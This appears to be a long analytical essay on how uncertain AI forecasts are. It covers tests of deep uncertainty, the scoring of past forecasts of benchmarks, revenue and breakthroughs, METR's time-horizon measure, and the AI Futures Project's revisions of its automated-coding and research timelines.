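Questions about AI usually have too many possible comparisons. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. People who ask how fast AI will change the economy can point to electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, or to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months.

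Forecasts are possible without a reference class where there is a good theory, as with asteroid impacts. Even a large reference class may not help if the cases stop being comparable. For example, a planner would learn little from thousands of past software projects about one that AI systems run by themselves.

### Test 6: Would the forecast change the outcome?

One sign of deep uncertainty is that a forecast could change the outcome it predicts. An analyst can check for this by imagining two very different published forecasts and asking who would act differently after reading each, and whether their reactions would noticeably change the outcome. For example, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that algorithms that predict house prices can influence the prices that later predictions are based on.

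A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose governments keep to an AI treaty only when they expect others to. If a published forecast gives the treaty a 90% chance of holding, they comply, and it holds nine times out of ten. If the forecast is 20%, they start secret projects as insurance, and it holds one time in five. Either forecast would be accurate in this invented example, and the forecaster could not choose between them by studying the treaty itself. A warning of disaster may instead prove false because it frightens people into preventing the disaster.

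However, some feedback makes the future easier to predict. When a company tells investors how much it will spend, its suppliers prepare for that amount and its managers have a reason to keep their word. Planners can also remove part of the problem by asking for conditional forecasts, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. For example, asking how likely a breach is with and without inspectors' access to data centres is more useful than asking only how likely a breach is.

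### Test 7: Do people disagree about what counts as a good result?

One test is to describe a future in detail, as if it had already happened, and ask the people affected whether they are pleased with it. If they accept the same facts but judge that future differently, that is a sign of deep uncertainty. For example, Grace and colleagues found AI researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The date when AI displaces humans is another example, because the institute noted that not everyone would regard displacement as bad. One reader asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that served their interests.

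Disagreements that seem to be about values may be about facts. One minister may want to slow AI down and another to speed it up, even though they have the same goals and disagree only about the danger. If each would recommend the other's policy after assuming the other's probabilities, their dispute is about the probabilities.

People can also agree on an action while disagreeing about almost everything else. One participant in the adversarial collaboration thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

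### The tests on two questions

The table applies the tests to spending on data centres in 2027 and to a treaty limiting AI development. The treaty is hypothetical, so some of its entries are judgements about how people would probably respond.

| Test | How much will the largest technology companies spend on data centres in 2027? | Would a treaty limiting AI development hold for ten years? |
|---|---|---|
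| 1. Agreed outcome | **Negative.** Companies publish their spending, so analysts only have to agree which firms and costs to count. | **Positive.** Governments might dispute whether a new training method, or a model that proved more capable than planned, was a breach. |
| 2. Model or parameters | **Mostly negative.** Most forecasts start from the companies' own plans. A model with a financial panic would give a much lower figure. | **Positive.** If fear of AI keeps states in line, it may hold. If only inspections do, it may fail quickly. |
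| 3. Equivalent wordings | **Negative.** Totals for four and nine companies differ, but simple addition explains why. | **Probably positive.** The chances that it "holds" and that "someone breaks it" might not add up to 100%. |
| 4. Lasting disagreement | **Negative.** The accounts settle the argument within about a year. | **Probably positive.** Experts would have little new evidence to bring them together. |
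| 5. Reference class | **Negative.** Analysts can compare several years of plans with results. | **Partly positive.** Countries have largely kept to the treaty protecting the ozone layer, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. |
| 6. Effect of the forecast | **Slightly positive.** A gloomy forecast could scare lenders, but companies have already signed many of the contracts. | **Positive.** A state that expects others to cheat has a reason to cheat first. |
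| 7. Agreed values | **Negative for a supplier** estimating demand, **positive for a government** deciding whether to encourage the spending. | **Positive.** Some would see a disaster avoided, others medical cures delayed. |

Spending mainly involves statistical uncertainty. The treaty involves at least scenario uncertainty. An analyst can describe how it might fail, through open withdrawal, secret cheating or a quarrel over what it covers, but has no reliable odds for any of these. The treaty also involves some recognised ignorance, because researchers might find a way of building dangerous systems that the treaty's drafters never considered.

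The number of positive tests is a poor guide to the level of uncertainty, because the tests overlap. A vaguely defined outcome can by itself make people answer two wordings of a question differently and argue for months, so it is best to start with test 1 and repeat the others once the question is precise. One positive test can also be enough, because a dispute over values alone makes a decision deeply uncertain, however good the forecast is.

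### False alarms

Experts may disagree in public because they have little reason to be accurate. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and anyone who forecasts an event in 2100 will probably die before the result is known. Some experts also gain from a particular answer. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies could move prediction market prices to influence what others believe about timelines, especially on distant questions where few people trade. A planner can check whether incentives explain a disagreement by looking separately at forecasters with nothing to gain, or by asking both sides to bet on a related question that will be settled within months.

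Experts also disagree when some of them have older information. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the set soon after the survey closed. The comparison isn't exact because the problems change over time. Still, an expert who had seen that result and one who hadn't could have disagreed by years, and sharing the result would have removed much of the difference.

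Two numbers may conflict only because they measure different things. The institute asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. Bouchard pointed out that the answers aren't probabilities, because a forecaster who is 51% sure that three in ten members will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. The institute corrected its report.

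A wide distribution doesn't by itself show that a question is deeply uncertain. Suppose a company that insures against hurricanes gives an 80% interval of $10 million to $2 billion for next year's claims. If it has made such forecasts for fifty years and about forty of the results fell inside the interval, its forecasts are well calibrated. The uncertainty is statistical, and the company can use the distribution to set prices and decide how much cash to hold. An AI forecaster who gives an interval of 2030 to 2035 for AGI looks far more certain, but has no such record to show that the interval is wide enough.

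## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The track record of AI forecasts is far shorter than the hurricane insurer's fifty years. But since 2022, several groups have collected probabilities for AI milestones and compared them with what happened. Their results show which kinds of forecast deserve some trust.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%. Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

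The score depends on calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and sharpness, which is how close the probabilities are to 0% or 100%. Suppose AI reaches five out of ten milestones. A forecaster who said 50% for all ten is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but hasn't helped anyone tell which milestones were more likely. Another forecaster gave 80% to five milestones, of which AI reached four, and 20% to the rest, of which it reached one. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores better, at 0.16. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would have been sharper but scored slightly worse, at 0.17, because the results didn't justify the extra confidence.

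The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review run by investors, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions in its editions from 2018 to 2025. The predictions did not include probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The same record would be poor if the forecasters had been nearly certain of each prediction, but excellent if they had thought each one unlikely.

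### The 2022 tournament

The largest early test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither side had changed the other's views much. The estimates of extinction risk quoted earlier come from this tournament.

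Participants also answered short-term questions, and 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
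| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

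If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500. But rapid improvement in language models explains all four, so they weren't independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year, by a factor of more than thirty.

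*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and that both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Still, the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Even so, a planner who wants a quick forecast of next year's benchmark score should probably start from the trend and depart from it only for a good reason.

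### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely were much better at predicting benchmark results a year ahead. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were junior, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. The table gives some of the results from Epoch AI. The last column shows the share of 80% intervals that contained the true figure, which should ideally be about 80%.

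| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
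| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On these four benchmarks, an average of 80% of the intervals contained the result, which is excellent calibration. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and everyone who answered a given question was predicting the same result.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median was also partly luck. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10 points too high among those who answered after it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports 138 forecasters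 before the announcement and 275 after. The two groups' errors largely cancelled out in the combined median.

The revenue forecasts were the least accurate, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. The companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast assumed revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. From the correct starting point, that would have given about $22 billion, still more than a quarter below the actual figure.

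Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, reports in Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and too low for revenue, which she predicted would be $17 billion. People often say that forecasters make the opposite mistakes, underestimating AI's test scores and overestimating its usefulness.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

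By late 2026, forecasters had mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

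Todd also scored forecasts he had made for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Three of the five results fell inside his intervals, and the other two were much higher than he expected. He had forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026.

The other miss was LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert on the panel expected a score of 14% in 2026, and Todd expected 23%. GPT-5.2 scored 33%, but this somewhat overstates the surprise because the model was tested on only 15 problems and solved five, according to a note on the Forecasting Research Institute's article. However, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, and a small sample can't easily explain an error that large.

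Todd's comparison is less rigorous than the tournament. He doesn't calculate Brier scores for the groups, and company leaders rarely give probabilities that anyone could score. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the result supports a view he already held, although he counts himself among those who underestimated progress. Still, most of the figures are public and easy to check.

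### Accuracy by kind of question

**Extrapolated benchmark trends** have the best record, but forecasters have tended to use trends that were too slow. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Cotra's forecast, published in Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026, looks more accurate. At that time, the longest task AI could complete half the time was just under five hours. Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, though on a new set of tasks.

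**Spending and computing power** are easier to forecast a year ahead, because the four largest spenders publish their plans, and they raised their 2026 plans by only 12–15% during the year. The panel's longer-range forecast is that the largest data centres will have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts in 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which can't be scored yet. Revenue has been much harder to predict. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

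Forecasts of **breakthroughs** have been by far the least accurate. In December 2024, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this. He made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

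**Effects on society** have mostly been smaller or slower than the technical progress might suggest. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The 2025 survey overestimated public concern about AI threefold. But most people on the panel underestimated how much AI would be used at work. They expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Forecasts of little change will look accurate until a large change happens, so this record gives limited reassurance.

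### Bias and wrong models

Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias that forecasters can correct. Todd identifies two mistakes behind his low forecasts. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he hadn't appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% implies a rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

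Planners can make similar corrections, but they shouldn't add a fixed amount to every forecast. The people who answered after the o3 announcement overshot on FrontierMath, and the 2025 survey overshot on SWE-bench. The misses of 2025 and 2026 also share a cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they provide much less evidence about the future than the same number of unrelated misses would. If the trend slows in 2027, a planner who has raised every forecast will overshoot.

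When a result falls far outside most forecasters' intervals, their model is probably wrong. That didn't quite happen with revenue in 2025. The result fell outside only 42% of the intervals, though that is about twice as many as it should have been. The forecasters understood that revenue was growing by a multiple each year, but they chose too small a multiple. They could fix this with a higher growth rate and wider intervals.

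The forecasts about mathematics look more like the result of a wrong model. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas than there turned out to be. On that view, rising FrontierMath scores were weak evidence of when AI would prove something new, so no adjustment to the trend would have produced the right date. A single event forecast at 7% could be bad luck, but hundreds of solved problems are hard to explain that way. In the terms used earlier, next year's revenue involves statistical uncertainty with poorly calibrated distributions, while the date of the next major breakthrough involves scenario uncertainty.

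### How accuracy changes over longer periods

Almost all the AI forecasts scored so far looked no more than about three years ahead. Records on other subjects go further, but they are easy to misread. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analysed 47,548 predictions on the website PredictionBook. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. The longer forecasts probably scored better because people ask easier questions about the distant future. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, earlier ones were generally less accurate. Only 1,369 of the predictions looked more than five years ahead, and the events in them happened less often than people expected.

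Most older expert forecasts are impossible to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* quotes a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The prediction gave no probability and is too vague to tell whether a chess computer would fulfill it. Open Philanthropy also thinks the claim that expert forecasts become little better than chance after five years is exaggerated. In the data usually cited for this claim, accuracy fell over three to five years, but not by much.

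The best long-range evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and other well-educated people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which borders would change. The table gives the Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the score for giving every country the average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

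| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts 25 years ahead can therefore be informative. Both groups were well calibrated, so the nuclear specialists beat the others mainly by better distinguishing likely countries from unlikely ones. Specialists on borders had no such advantage, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast.

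The evidence from Tetlock and colleagues transfers poorly to AI. They chose slow-moving subjects, such as borders, to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI capabilities have changed substantially within two years. Nuclear specialists could study decades of earlier weapons programmes, but there is no comparable history for forecasting AI's effect on the economy in 2046. The samples were also small, with only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

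A good record on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Using AI forecasters doesn't avoid this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI now predicts about as well as the best humans on a standard set of questions. Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. New systems join the main rankings 50 days after entering, so even an undisputed win would mostly show skill at predicting the next few weeks.

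Past scores are especially misleading for forecasts of catastrophes. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no war occurred. If one had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Forecasters who give AI disaster a very low probability will likewise score better every year until one happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because, when an event occurs, the penalty grows without limit as the forecast probability approaches zero. This gives forecasters a stronger reason to take small risks seriously, but if no disaster happens, we still can't tell from the scores whether the risk was low or we were lucky.

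## How uncertain are AI timelines?

Planners most often ask for forecasts of when AI will be able to take over the work of programmers, researchers and eventually almost everyone. Nobody can yet score these forecasts for accuracy, and some of the dates are much more uncertain than others.

### Four milestones

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, gives a separate date for each milestone, which makes its forecasts easier to check than most. The first three milestones below follow its definitions. The fourth comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

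- **Automated coding:** the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Automated research:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. The group calls such a system a "Superhuman AI Researcher".
- **Expert level at all cognitive tasks:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually everything people do by thinking.
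- **Transformation of the economy:** AI is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, and is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned.

Even a single forecaster's dates depend on the milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027. At that time, Kokotajlo gave automated research a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so the median for research was about a year later.

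Forecasts also differ in their political assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who expects governments or companies to slow it down should add time to those dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines. One is the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, which could come well before any visible effect on the economy.

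### How METR measures the length of task AI can do

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence about automated coding, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A time horizon is a length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. It isn't the time for which an AI system can work alone, and AI usually finishes the same task several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

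1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. The tasks have clear criteria for success, so a program can score the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on tasks of each length.

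The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

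*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The earlier figure of 4.2 months used only a starting point and an end point. The analysis *METR Time Horizons* had found a similar pace early in the year and included a possible return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, which hasn't happened.

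The doubling time of METR's AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace they grow by that factor in a little over four months.

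An error that grows with task length would matter more. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If its estimates for the longest tasks are too high, the recent growth is exaggerated. Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

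A larger problem for planners is deciding which work the horizon describes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds a much larger gap. For the same models at 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

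If both horizons grew at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap between them would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly, in which case the gap will widen. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses.

### The contested threshold and the contested curve

To turn a time horizon into a date for automated coding, a forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must be and how it will grow until then, and the data don't determine either.

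In the AI Futures Project's model of December 2025, Eli Lifland required a horizon of about 125 years for automated coding. A horizon longer than any career makes sense if METR's tasks are so much tidier than real work that AI needs a very large margin on them. Kokotajlo required three years, then lowered this to one year in April because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. A commenter on the project's December update suggested that a month might be enough because AI works so much faster than people. The AI Futures Project now says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to automated coding.

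METR fits an exponential curve, in which every doubling takes the same time. It fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too, so the data can't show when growth will level off.

Kokotajlo expects each doubling to take less time than the last. One argument for this uses a simple model in which an AI starts a task ahead of a person but then progresses more slowly. Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 5 points an hour. If the AI gains 3 points an hour, the person catches up after 10 / (5 − 3) = 5 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI improves to 4 points an hour, its horizon is 10 hours. If it improves by the same amount again, to 5 points an hour, the person never catches up and the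 horizon is infinite.

The same reader objected that neither people nor AI systems keep gaining at a constant rate, because extra time eventually stops helping. He also pointed out that an AI with a horizon of several human careers would be superhuman, even though that horizon is finite. This is a good reply to the claim that the horizon *must* become infinite, but it doesn't show that growth will stay exponential in the range that matters for automated coding.

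The table shows how these choices change the date. It starts from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Horizon required | Doublings slow to 7 months | Doublings stay at 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | May 2028 | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| One year | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2028 |
| 125 years | Mid-2034 | Late 2030 | Early 2029 |

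The dates span almost seven years, and requiring 80% reliability, as Kokotajlo does, would make them all later. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date in the centre of the table by only about two months, so most of the uncertainty is structural.

In August, the AI Futures Project added a method with a clearer threshold. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the project assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts automated coding in May 2028.

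This method's weakest input is its estimate of today's uplift. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff reported an average of 4. With a starting uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's other numbers give spring 2030. With a starting uplift of 4 and the 3.5-month doubling time that the staff surveys suggest, the date is about May 2027.

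### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a scenario in which AI took over AI research during 2027. The writers didn't consider 2027 the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario, though 2027 was still the most likely year. The other writers expected later dates, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

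| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model, in which AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | A faster METR trend, and Kokotajlo's lower threshold |
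| August 2026 | Automated coding | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and company revenue |
| November 2026 | Automated research | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Between these updates, the group also compared events with the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

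The November revision was the largest, because it brought forward the date for a harder milestone. It followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before. METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now think automated research will probably arrive in 2027, and they give expert-level AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

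Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

### Did the new dates fall inside the old distributions?

A forecaster with a wide probability distribution over AI timelines should expect their median to move a lot, since new evidence may rule out large parts of the range. A revision counts against the earlier forecast only if that forecast gave the new date almost no probability.

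The revisions up to August pass this test. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for expert-level AI ran from 2027 to after 2050, with a median of 2030 and a 27% chance by the end of 2028. AI can't be expert at everything before it can code, so Kokotajlo must have given automated coding at least a 27% chance by then. A median of mid-2028 was well inside that distribution. The first move, from 2028 to late 2029, was also small for someone who had put half the probability after 2028.

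The August distributions for automated coding were wide as well, though not equally wide:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's figures imply perhaps a 20% chance that automated coding would arrive by the end of 2027, and a lower chance for automated research. In November, he therefore came to expect something he had thought fairly unlikely three months earlier. Kokotajlo's view changed less. Neither had come close to ruling out 2027.

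The model behind the dates did much worse. Even its fastest version, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The December model had moved the dates later mainly because it assumed a modest speed-up at this stage, and that assumption now appears to be wrong. The old model may not be so far off if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range. But on the central estimate it failed, even though the change in the dates it helped to produce stayed within a wide distribution.

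This makes the new dates harder to trust. One method in the November update keeps the old model and discards every run that doesn't match the observed speed-up, which gives a median of February 2027 for automated research. If fewer than one run in 25 matches, the result depends on how the model behaves in extreme cases that nobody has tested. Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They looked into why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

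Agreement between methods had already given false reassurance once. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue produced similar dates for automated coding, but all three relied on the same model of how automation speeds up research.

The last three revisions all went in the same direction, which may mean the forecasters had been reacting too slowly. This is weak evidence, because three revisions would all match one time in four even if each were equally likely to go either way. Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their minds in November were catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier. He puts the chance of automated research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

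### Disagreement about definitions and about the world

Other forecasters give much later dates. In results from June 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AGI, as the panel defines it, in about 2050. In late 2026, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Ord's median for transformation is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

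These dates are between 11 and 23 years later than the 2027 date for automated research. Because the dates are for different milestones, they don't show how much of that gap would remain if everyone answered the same question.

Forecasts with nearly the same wording give a better idea of the uncertainty. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, according to Ord. Differences in definition can't explain much of that 18-year gap. The August table is an even clearer case, because three colleagues forecast automated coding using the same definition and the same basic model. Their dates for a 10% chance are within five months of each other, but their dates for a 90% chance are up to 40 years apart. They broadly agree about how soon it could happen but disagree about how long it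 might take if something goes wrong.

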